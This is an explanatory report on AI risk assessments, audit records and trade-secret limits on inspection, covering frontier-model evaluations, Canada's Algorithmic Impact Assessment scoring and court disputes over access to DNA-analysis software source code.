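# Risk assessments and audit records in decisions on AI disclosure and pre-release safeguards

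## What the records are and who may look behind them

Organisations that build or buy AI systems often write down, before release, what harm a system could do and why they think it is safe enough to use. Testing and daily operation produce other records, which people can use later to work out what the system did. Courts, regulators, customers and outside testers rely on both kinds of record, and sometimes ask to examine the system itself. The owner may refuse because the system's parts are trade secrets (information that is valuable because competitors do not have it) or because revealing them would be dangerous.

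OpenAI once gave METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own internal results. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of yes-or-no assurance as the least a developer can disclose about its tests. The assurance alone does not give the tester the company's methods, scores or transcripts. If the tester asks for those, the company has to decide what to show, to whom and on what terms.

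### Risk assessments and audit records

A risk assessment is a written judgement of what harm a system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the safeguards are enough. Developers of frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) publish theirs as "system cards" or "model cards". Some write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, contains a detailed template called the Model Report. In it, a developer gives its reasons for judging the risks acceptable, names the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and explains how it decided to go ahead.

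A risk assessment is good evidence of what its authors foresaw and decided, and of the reasons they were willing to put on paper. A company that listed a harm before release cannot easily claim afterwards that nobody expected it. The document is weaker evidence of how the system behaves, since its authors usually work for the organisation that wants to release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. It adds that readers of published material can seldom tell under what conditions a test took place, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Accurate results can also mislead, because some developers report only how a model scored with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

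An audit record is a log or file, kept during testing or use, from which others can reconstruct what a system did and who decided what. Many ordinary logs fall short of this. Engineers keep them to find faults, and often nobody has checked whether a stranger could follow them a year later. NIST's *audit trail*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards institute, sets the bar at a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct the events leading up to an operation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for supervising AI systems that act on their own in other software, has stricter conditions:

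- every entry follows the same fixed format;
- the record is complete by design;
- tampering leaves a trace;
- an auditor who holds only part of the record can still put limits on what the system did.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists what belongs in an AI agent's records: inputs, calls to other software, outputs and outcomes, along with traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) also want records of human decisions, such as who approved a change or waived a requirement, and why. They imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was answering, which instructions were active, who had approved that version and whether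 anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

A log is therefore the better evidence of what happened, provided someone decided beforehand to record the right things. Tamper-evidence can reveal later changes to the log, but not events that were never logged. Reasoning traces need particular care because a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. The European Commission also warns in its chapter that by the time a developer learns of a serious incident, the information about what led up to it may be lost, overwritten or fragmented.

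A log of the system's actions also doesn't show what anyone expected of it. An investigator needs the assessment for that, and can then check the two records against each other. If the assessment describes a committee that approved release after a second round of tests, the log should contain those tests, dated before the approval. The Model Report allows a little of this cross-checking, because it has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the regulator can ask for more.

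### Components and kinds of access

A component is a part of an AI system that someone can inspect, such as source code, model weights, training data or system instructions. Inspection here means that someone outside the organisation that made the system examines components or records.

The component that matters depends on the kind of system. A conventional program's rules are in its source code, which a specialist can read. In a model that has learned from data, the code mostly describes how to train and run the model. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training, which nobody can read like a text. System instructions are standing directions that a model receives before the user's question. Many products also have separate filters that screen questions and answers.

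Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty sources of information that a company could open to an auditor, from queries to the model to attendance at staff meetings. They fall roughly into these groups:

| Kind of access | What the outsider can do | What the owner exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Querying only ("black-box") | Send inputs and study outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Little more than a customer sees, unless the outsider gets a version without safeguards |
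| Partial view inside ("grey-box") | See, for example, the probability of each possible next word, or retrain the model on chosen data | Clues to the model's size and architecture |
| Full view inside ("white-box") | Examine weights and internal activity, and in some definitions training data | The most valuable parts of the system |
| Documents and logs | Read test reports, system logs, approval emails, board minutes | Methods, plans and past mistakes |
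| Interviews | Question engineers, executives and the people who run a process | Practices that nobody wrote down |

Source code does not fit neatly into one row because outsiders can have different levels of access to it. They may only be allowed to read it on a screen in a locked room, or they may receive a working copy, which they need to run new tests.

One kind of access rarely replaces another. Someone with the weights does not know why the board approved the release, and interviews will not uncover a hidden fault in the model. The level of access also varies within each row. For its internal tests, a developer can offer an assurance, a description of the methods with sample sizes, or the full reports with transcripts. Time also limits access. Charnock and colleagues report that the European code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, yet two external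 testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Deeper access has revealed dangerous behaviour that querying missed, though it costs more to arrange and secure.

### Five readers, different rights

Public disclosure makes information available to everyone, including competitors, and no court can make it secret again. In a confidential inspection, a court, regulator or reviewer sees the information but may not pass it on. Redaction removes passages from a document before others may read it, so the owner can give different readers different versions.

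Readers of these records want different things. Members of the public want to know whether they can trust a product. A person harmed by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, wants the reasons for that decision and may not need the model's weights. A court needs evidence on a disputed point, and both sides must have a fair chance to challenge it. A regulator checks whether a company has obeyed the law. An external evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews its risk assessment, usually works under a contract that the developer helped to write.

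European trade-secret law leaves room for these differences. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) does not override other laws that require a company to disclose its secrets to the public or to an authority. An authority that receives a secret this way is still bound by any duty of confidentiality it has. In lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, judges can limit access to the evidence to a few people, including at least one person from each party and the parties' lawyers, and can publish the judgment without its confidential parts. Similarly, under the European Commission's chapter, the regulator receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, while the public gets a summary where one is necessary.

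Private evaluators rely on contracts and physical controls. Brundage and colleagues mention non-disclosure agreements, monitored company laptops, work on the developer's premises, and the "clean rooms" where companies examine each other's sensitive files before a merger.

As a result, outsiders hear the inspector's conclusion but cannot check it, so much depends on whether the inspector was independent and free to publish. At present, the same authors report, the contracts are rarely public, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Among other remedies, they propose a rule from financial auditing that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

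### What counts as a trade secret

Under the European Union's directive, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

1. It is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

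US federal law is much the same. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), in the chapter on trade secrets, sets two conditions: reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and independent economic value, "actual or potential", from its not being generally known to others who could profit from it. The model jury instruction of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, lists three elements because it makes actual secrecy a separate one. The American definition expressly covers methods, processes, procedures and code.

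Much of what an AI developer knows can qualify as a trade secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, includes training data, system instructions and "knowledge of what does not work". If a company spent months on a training method that failed, a rival who learned of the failure could save the same months. The result has value because it is secret, and it qualifies so long as the company guarded it. Test methods can qualify too. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient safety test that a competitor could rebuild from its basic premise alone, so the developer might redact the entire procedure from its public safety document and still comply with the law. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability could be a trade secret.

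Under both definitions, information can be a trade secret regardless of how much it matters to anyone's safety. The European directive has a separate exception for people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the public interest. It also excludes trivial information and the ordinary skills of employees. A trade secret does not give its holder a monopoly, since anyone may study or test a product on the market and draw conclusions from it, unless a valid contract forbids this. An outsider who learns something by querying a public chatbot is therefore in a very different position from one who received a confidential file.

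Often nobody decides whether a trade secret claim is valid until the parties argue it in court, and until then a company has good reason to treat doubtful material as secret. Hattingh argues that a disclosure law with no procedure for contesting redactions in effect presumes that they are valid. Legislators can add such a procedure, although in the United States the constitutional protection of property may limit how far they can force companies to disclose trade secrets.

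### Security reasons for withholding

Some information is dangerous in the wrong hands, whatever its commercial value. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards. Someone who knows how a filter decides what to block can write requests that get past it, and a detailed account of how a model might help build a biological weapon could help someone build one. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a project supported by Google, sorts the security risks of outside access into seven categories, including model theft, safety bypass, accidental exposure and access that persists after the evaluation ends.

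The two grounds often overlap, as they do for weights, but they need separate treatment. Trade secrecy protects the owner against competitors, so it is a weaker reason to refuse a reader who does not compete and has agreed to confidentiality. A security objection may still apply to that reader if their computers are easy to break into, but it covers only the dangerous detail. A developer can remove a pathogen's name from a test report and leave in the score, the sample size and the finding that a safeguard failed. A redaction marked only "confidential" does not show which reason applies. Hattingh's proposal for US state law depends on the distinction. Under it, trade secrecy would give way where the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk, but the security grounds would remain.

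### The order of work before release

A mitigation is a change to a system, its access rules or its monitoring meant to lower a stated risk. A developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs, or initially limit access to vetted users.

Risk assessment usually runs in a loop. The developer identifies the risks, tests the model for them and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with a limit it should have set beforehand. If the risk is too high, it adds mitigations and tests again, since a filter that works in theory may fail against a determined user. Reviewers then examine the evidence, and someone with the authority decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Under the European Commission's chapter, the limits must include a safety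 margin for weak tests and for mitigations that people circumvent, and a developer may proceed only once it has judged the risks acceptable. The developer resumes the work after release if an incident or a substantial change to the model undermines that judgement.

Outside evaluators have more influence if they see the model before the last round of mitigations, when their findings can still prompt a new filter or a delay. Once the final report is written, they can do little more than confirm or dispute it. But Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change a good deal during a 20-day evaluation, in which case the version tested may differ from the one released. Unless the records identify both versions, nobody can tell afterwards whether the findings applied to the released model.

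## Canada's impact score and the government's right to inspect software

Canada's federal departments must assess the risk of any software that makes, or helps an official make, decisions on matters such as benefits, permits and immigration cases. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, introduced this requirement in 2019 in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. They answer a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system on one of four levels. Systems at higher levels need more review and approval from more senior officials. If a department licenses the software from a company, it must also secure the government's right to access and test the software.

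The directive covers only systems used in decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. These include systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, according to the government's guide to the directive's scope (Government of Canada, 2024). A chatbot that helps public servants draft emails falls outside it, as do research projects and systems still in a test environment.

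The government last amended the directive on June 24, 2025, after a fourth review. An official timeline, the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, gives the aims as more transparency, stronger accountability of senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from November 2024, sets the old wording beside the proposed wording. The final text numbers some clauses differently, so the draft is a good but imperfect guide to the rules now in force. Its main changes were these:

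- a senior official has to approve the assessment, where previously the department only had to complete and release it;
- tests before launch have to cover accuracy and human rights as well as bias;
- staff have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which a person overrode the system;
- the department has to send the Treasury Board's staff, the Secretariat, a summary of how the system meets the directive before it goes live.

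The record of overrides could be valuable in an audit, since it shows where people who knew the case disagreed with the software. The older text required departments to document the system's decisions, but not these disagreements.

### From answers to a level

Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigations, and the answers carry different numbers of points.

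| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigations | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. Mitigation points are totaled separately, for measures such as consulting the people affected, checking that data is representative, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. A department deducts 15% from the raw score only if it earns at least 80% of the possible mitigation points. The result is the current score, and its percentage determines the system's level. Level I, where the Secretariat expects hardly any impact, covers scores of 25% or less. Level II, for moderate impact, goes up to 50%, and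 level III, for high impact, goes up to 75%. Level IV, for the most serious effects, covers all higher scores.

Suppose a system that helps officers assess disability claims has a raw score of 54%, or about 91 points, which puts it in level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, or 79%, the system stays there. One more point takes the department past 80%, and the full 15% deduction applies. The current score is then 54% × 0.85 = 45.9%, which moves the system to level II.

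The deduction lowers a system by one level when its raw score is roughly 26% to 29%, 51% to 58%, or 76% to 88%, and it can never lower a system by more than that. Because the deduction is proportional to the raw score, it matters most at level IV, where more than half of the range can drop to level III.

An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions worth 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth 46. The Secretariat has since added questions and points to both sets, but has kept the 80% threshold and the 15% deduction.

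Adding up points from unrelated areas can hide a serious problem in one of them. The impact questions cover whether a decision is reversible, how long its effects last and what it does to people's rights, health and income. A system that scored the maximum on all of them and nothing elsewhere would get 31%, which is level II. Few real systems would score this way, because grave decisions usually involve sensitive data too. Still, a simple program that makes irreversible decisions from well-organized data could receive a lower level than its consequences warrant.

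Gaps in a department's knowledge can also lower the score. The Secretariat tells staff who do not know an answer to choose the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer. The rule could therefore favour a department that bought software without learning how it works.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the spring 2025 wording of the questionnaire, which requires departments to state whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether its process is hard to explain. Both questions are in the algorithm section, where points count as risk. That section is worth at most 15 points, or 9% of the total, so a vendor's secrecy can raise the score only a little.

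### What each level requires

The November 2024 draft attaches these duties to the levels:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that also points to the published explanation | Notice that also points to the published explanation |
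| Explanation | General account of how the system works | General account, plus individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | As for level II | As for level II |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone, but people can override it | As for level I | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

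An assistant deputy minister is the senior official responsible for the programme, and a deputy head is the department's top official. Under the previous text, systems at the two lower levels needed no special approval, and level I systems needed no notice.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that peer review is compulsory from level II upwards. A department can choose academics or researchers from a non-governmental organisation, but it can also choose government experts or hire a consultant, so the reviewer may not be independent of the government. The department must publish either the complete review or a plain-language summary.

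In the disability claims example, moving from level III to level II would not change the peer review or the individual reasons for refusals. But the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision, and a less senior official would give the approval. A system that drops from level IV to level III no longer needs a second reviewer or the Treasury Board's approval. One that drops from level II to level I no longer needs any peer review, and the department no longer has to give refused applicants individual reasons.

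### Should good mitigations reduce scrutiny?

The deduction is reasonable because a well-tested system with a working appeal process is less likely to do harm than the same system without them, and because a department has more reason to invest in safeguards if they lower its score. The final score also takes into account whether the department followed through on its plans. At the design stage, the department states in the questionnaire whether it will consult people or test for unfair results. Before launch, it states whether it has done so, and officials must be ready to produce documents on request.

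The same department builds the safeguards, awards itself points for them and benefits from the lower level. A reviewer could check its answers, and the draft tells reviewers to examine the assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system. But a department with a raw score of 28% can use the deduction to reach 23.8%, which is level I. No reviewer is required at that level, so the department can avoid review by the person best placed to question its account of its mitigations.

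Some duties also depend little on the likelihood of error. A person who loses a benefit needs to know why, even if the department consulted widely and cleaned its data. Audit trails help officials find mistakes, but some decisions can't be reversed even after a mistake is found.

The Secretariat is stricter elsewhere in the same guidance, where it says that departments cannot lower a system's level by carrying out the measures the directive requires at that level. Only a new assessment with updated information can change the level. It is hard to see why an audit trail on the questionnaire should count towards a lower level when a peer review that the level requires does not. A sounder rule would tie peer review, human decisions and senior approval to the raw score. The deduction could still reduce lighter duties, such as how often staff repeat their training.

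### Putting inspection rights in the contract

The directive deals with commercial secrecy when the government buys software. In the version in force from 2023, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* obliges a department that uses a proprietary licence to ensure four things:

1. The vendor delivers all released versions of its software components to the department, which keeps them safe.
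2. The government retains the right to access and test the system, including those versions, when a specific audit, investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case makes it necessary.
3. The government may authorise outside parties to review and audit the components.
4. Safeguards protect the material against unauthorised disclosure.

Delivery matters because software changes. If someone challenges a decision two years later, an investigator with the archived versions can test the one that was running when the decision was made. The 2024 draft turned this into a general duty to obtain and keep every released version of a component, proprietary or not, and retained the rights to test the system and bring in outsiders. In its current guidance, the Secretariat still refers to the clause on access to proprietary systems and tells departments to take legal advice on licences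 and trade secrets, which may limit what they can access and test.

Under this arrangement, the government can inspect an algorithm without anyone having to prove that it is not a trade secret. The vendor can keep it secret from competitors while letting the government or an authorised reviewer see it in confidence. A department has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can still choose another supplier. If it omits the access clause, the vendor may later refuse access or charge for it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives regulators a statutory route to source code that does not depend on a purchase contract.

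The right belongs to the government, so a refused applicant or a journalist cannot use it to demand the code. It also applies only when officials decide that an investigation is necessary, and their own department may have chosen the software and approved its use. Both versions of the text refer to "software components" without mentioning model weights or training data. That wording is probably enough for a conventional program, but a careful contract for a system that has learned from data would also name the weights and training data.

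*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 entries in the federal AI register and found that vendors had developed 38.1% of the systems, while departments had built 43.3% themselves. Microsoft appeared 46 times. Many of these products fall outside the directive because they play no part in decisions about people. Where the directive applies, a department that relies heavily on one large supplier may find it harder to insist on unusual inspection terms.

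### What the public can see

Departments have to publish the final assessment on the government's open-data site in English and French. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced the 2023 changes to senior officials. Since those changes, departments have had to publish both the assessment and the peer-review findings before launch. The 2024 draft also calls for a general explanation of the system that includes the results of any reviews or audits. The public could use this explanation to learn the outcome of a confidential inspection without seeing the vendor's code.

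The public's access to source code may have narrowed. The 2023 text required departments to release custom source code that the government owned, except for classified data and information exempt from disclosure under access law. The 2024 draft removed this requirement and added protecting intellectual property to the directive's aims on publishing information. The compliance summary goes to the Secretariat, and the draft does not require anyone to publish it in full.

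One published assessment covers a machine-learning system for employment insurance files. According to Das and colleagues, the system identifies cases in which recalculating a claim would change nothing, so that staff can set them aside. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give it a raw score of 30 points (24% of the earlier tool's maximum) and a mitigation score of 29 (63%). The mitigation score was too low to earn a deduction, but the raw score already put the system in level I, so the rules at the time required neither a peer review nor a public notice. Readers can see the department's reasons for this outcome, including its assurance that officers will recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file. Without a peer review, though, they must rely on the department's claim that the system picks the right cases.

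The federal AI register gives only a rough idea of how many systems might need such an assessment. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Government of Canada, 2025) describes a register of more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Many need no assessment, because the register includes early experiments and internal tools. Das and colleagues found that only 39% of its entries, about 160 systems, were in production. They classed 86% of all entries as internal tools for efficiency, though an internal tool can still help an officer decide someone's case.

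Readers of the register cannot easily tell which systems lack a compulsory assessment. Das and colleagues describe register fields for a system's purpose, users, status, data sources and vendor, but none for its impact level. The government assembled the register from existing material, including published assessments, answers to Parliament and access-to-information requests, so a system that did not appear in that material could be missing from the register.

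Some entries are much more candid than others. Das and colleagues found that many describe a system as a pilot or an experiment, which at least warns readers that it may not work. Others advertise accuracy or speed without mentioning errors. The entry for a tool that verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers refers only to "certain criteria" that a case must meet, and does not discuss poor images or new kinds of fraud. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output, and 24.4% do not specify their data practices. The researchers studied the descriptions rather than the systems, so there may be careful work behind a vague entry, but an outsider can check little of it.

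According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research organisation, the Secretariat team that oversees the assessment calls it a work in progress. The team invited comments on proposed changes to the directive in its slides for the fourth review, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2024). The draft's new duties to approve assessments and submit a compliance summary suggest that the Secretariat wanted firmer assurance than departments had been giving, but they do not show how many assessments were late, missing or wrong.

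A second version of the register is due by the end of 2026. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises details of how each model was trained, how its operators check quality and what they do about bias. In June 2026 it reported "substantial progress". The commitment does not mention impact levels, so readers may still have to match systems to assessments by hand.

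## DNA software and the defence's access to its source code

A Canadian department can secure inspection rights in a contract before it buys software. Defendants have no contract with the company whose program links them to a crime, so they have to ask a judge for access to its source code. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court granted such a request for TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA from several people at once. In 2022 New York's highest court upheld a trial judge's refusal to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code.

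### How the software interprets a mixed sample

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a set of places on the genome, called loci, where people often differ. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent, and a laboratory tells them apart by length. If only one person left the sample, an analyst can list the alleles and compare them with a suspect's. This comparison is much harder when three people have handled the same gun. Their alleles overlap, the process of copying the DNA for testing produces false signals, and with very little DNA the test may miss some alleles or pick up stray ones. An analyst often cannot be sure how many people contributed.

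Probabilistic genotyping software uses a statistical model to weigh the profiles that could have produced such a result. It then reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the laboratory's data if the suspect contributed, divided by their probability if an unrelated person did instead.

Suppose a stain contains DNA from a victim and one other person, and one locus shows alleles 8, 11 and 14. The victim has 8 and 11, so the other person must have 14, either twice or paired with 8 or 11. The suspect has 11 and 14, which fits. If 9% of the population would fit equally well, the likelihood ratio at this locus is 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11. Multiplying this by a ratio of 20 from a second, independent locus would give a combined ratio of about 220.

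If the suspect has an allele that the test did not find, a simple comparison might rule the suspect out. The software instead estimates the chance that the test missed the allele. Programmers have to decide how to model such errors, and different choices can give different ratios for the same sample.

If, before considering the DNA result, 10,000 other people were each as likely as the suspect to have left the DNA, a likelihood ratio of 220 makes the odds that the suspect left it 220 to 10,000, or a chance of about 2%. People can easily mistake the ratio itself for the odds of guilt.

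### The request for TrueAllele's code

Two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd in April 2017, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). One person died and a ten-year-old girl was wounded. The officers arrested Pickett and a second man a few blocks away, and police found two handguns and a ski mask along their escape routes. Ordinary analysis of two samples from the mask indicated that Pickett was the main contributor. The samples from the guns, and one more from the mask, did not meet the criteria for that method, so the prosecution sent the data to Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that makes TrueAllele. The program identified Pickett as a source of DNA on one of the guns, a revolver, and on the mask, but did not link the other man to any sample.

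No New Jersey court had yet ruled on TrueAllele. The trial judge therefore held a Frye hearing, at which a judge decides whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method behind an expert's testimony. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the audit records of its development, including test results, bug reports and change logs. The defence's expert was Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had already reviewed the code of two similar programs, FST and STRmix.

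Perlin objected that the code was a trade secret. Cybergenetics had a patent on the program, but the patent documents did not disclose the code, and at least ten other groups had developed similar software. The appeals court agreed that the code qualified, because the company had guarded it closely. By then the two sides were mostly arguing about the terms of an inspection. The prosecution had dropped some of the company's first demands, such as a requirement that the expert hand over all notes, but the remaining differences were large:

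| Term | Prosecution's offer | Defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Place and equipment | The prosecutor's office, on a supplied computer, under supervision | A stand-alone computer supplied by the company |
| Notes and copies | Pen and paper only | Notes, software tools and screenshots of relevant lines |
| Penalty for a breach | Automatic liability of $1 million, even for negligence, with $3 million of insurance | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breaches |

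TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Perlin estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read them all, and argued that access was unreasonable and immaterial to the case. The court cited the same figure against the prosecution's offer, reasoning that nobody could meaningfully review that much code with a pen. The estimate assumes that a reviewer would read every line in order, but an expert who can search and run the code would start with the parts most likely to affect the likelihood ratio.

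The trial judge refused the defence's request in June 2020. The appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021 and set out four factors for judges to consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from expert testimony;
2. how specific the request is;
3. what means are available to protect the company's intellectual property;
4. any other relevant facts particular to the case.

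A defendant has to show a particular need for the material. In an earlier case, the same court had set aside an order to produce a ballistics scanner's algorithms because nothing in the record supported the request. Pickett supported his request with a 24-page declaration from Adams and an itemised list. He also had a precedent from 2008, when the state's Supreme Court ordered the maker of a breathalyzer to disclose its source code and reviewers found significant errors. The prosecution resisted disclosure, but a prosecutor had conceded that nobody independent had ever examined the code, and the state's Attorney General conceded on appeal that disclosure would not harm the prosecution.

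The court told the trial judge to compel production of the code and related records under a protective order, which lets named people use confidential material for a case but penalises them if they pass it on. The judges left the details to the trial court, but noted that a federal court in California that hears many high-value patent disputes has a model order that allows experts to print portions of code and sets no financial penalty. The defendant's own expert would inspect the code, whereas courts in the EU can themselves examine a secret in confidence and weigh it against a person's rights. The ruling did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable or require any change to the program.

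### Do validation studies make inspection unnecessary?

The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies, conducted since 2009 by Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both, that tested TrueAllele on DNA samples. Some used mixtures prepared in a laboratory from known profiles, and others used samples from real cases. If a program consistently gives high ratios for people who contributed DNA and low ratios for people who did not, one can reasonably ask what reading its code would add. A Pennsylvania court accepted this argument in 2012. By the time of the Pickett ruling, eighteen courts had rejected requests for an independent evaluation of TrueAllele's code. The guidelines for American forensic laboratories also call for testing and do not require code review.

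The New Jersey Appellate Division gave the studies less weight because of who had carried them out. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six, and the seventh acknowledged his guidance. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president had called for evaluation by groups unconnected to a program's developers, and for a check that the software correctly carries out its method. The many favourable rulings had a similar weakness, because many of the later courts relied on the Pennsylvania decision, and the judges in that case had only two studies to consider, both with Perlin as an author.

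These are good reasons to want independent tests, but an outsider can run many tests without seeing the code. Cybergenetics already let people try TrueAllele online without buying it.

The court also argued that a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against. A laboratory can compare a breathalyzer reading with a blood test, but it cannot look up the correct ratio for a stain on a gun. That is true of a single stain, but testers can check whether the ratios are exaggerated across many samples from known people. If the ratios are sound, no more than about one unrelated person in a thousand should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. This check is impractical for very large ratios, because directly testing a rate of one in a billion would take billions of comparisons.

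Testing has a more serious limit if the software treats some inputs differently from others. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, two software experts who filed a brief in the case, warned that correct results on the tested samples do not guarantee correct results on the rest. Dozens of studies can miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. Upturn, a technology policy group, added that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. Even a perfect study of an older version could not rule out an error introduced later. The defence could use the change logs to find out what had changed and the code to see how.

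### What reviewers found in FST and STRmix

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and prosecutors used its results in thousands of criminal cases. After a federal judge ordered disclosure of the code, Adams found a function that dropped some loci from the calculation without telling the user. One trigger was allele frequencies that added up to more than 0.97. The publications about FST and its validation materials gave no sign that the developers intended this. There is some suggestion that the function was added after a validation study, in which case that study tested a different program.

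Dropping a locus can raise or lower the ratio, because that locus may have strengthened or weakened the link to the suspect. The New Jersey Appellate Division concluded that the software overestimated the likelihood of guilt, but did not say in how many cases the function had changed a result. The medical examiner's office later announced that it would phase FST out. Heimdahl and Matthews also credited the discoveries with overturning a high-profile conviction.

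The evidence on STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, is less clear. Heimdahl and Matthews counted at least thirteen coding faults and wrote that one had affected 60 criminal cases, 24 of which needed new likelihood ratios. The developer acknowledged that this fault had been in the program since 2012, nearly three years before it became public. The court wrote that STRmix had produced false results in all 60 cases. But the newspaper article it cited reported that the original and corrected ratios appeared to be the same, so there is little evidence that the fault changed the case against anyone.

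The court also conceded that testing had found STRmix's errors before anyone found them by reading the code. Adams maintained that his 2015 review had identified potential problems he could not have learned about any other way. On February 16, 2021, less than two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) published a statement saying that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its record. On the same day, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information.

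FST therefore supports the case for inspection much more strongly than STRmix does. Reviewers of FST's code found undocumented behaviour that validation had missed, and the owner withdrew the program. STRmix shows an error can persist for years in software that laboratories have validated, but also that more testing can find it. STRmix also provides some evidence on whether disclosure harms a developer's business. Its code had to be disclosed under a protective order in Illinois, and defence lawyers still described it as TrueAllele's leading competitor in 2021.

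### New York's different answer

In *People v. Williams* (2020), a narrow majority of New York's Court of Appeals held that a trial judge should not have admitted FST's output without a full hearing on whether scientists accepted it, as *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) recounts. When John Wakefield challenged TrueAllele, the trial judge had already held such a hearing.

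Quimbee's *People v. Wakefield*, a summary for law students, lists the evidence from that hearing. The judge heard that TrueAllele had done well in peer-reviewed publications, that the federal government and several states used it, and that courts in three other states had admitted its results. He admitted the TrueAllele results without giving the defence the code, and a jury convicted Wakefield. On appeal, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *The People v. John Wakefield*, wrote that the trial judge had not abused his discretion in finding the method generally accepted and had not erred in refusing the request for the code.

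The two courts applied the same Frye test to the same program, but at different stages of the case. Pickett's hearing was still under way, so his expert's findings could inform the judge's decision on whether to admit the evidence. The New York judges were reviewing a finished trial and asked only whether the trial judge's conclusion was within reasonable bounds. The New Jersey court also counted computer science among the fields whose acceptance TrueAllele needed, so in its view approval from DNA specialists could not establish whether the programmers had coded the method correctly.

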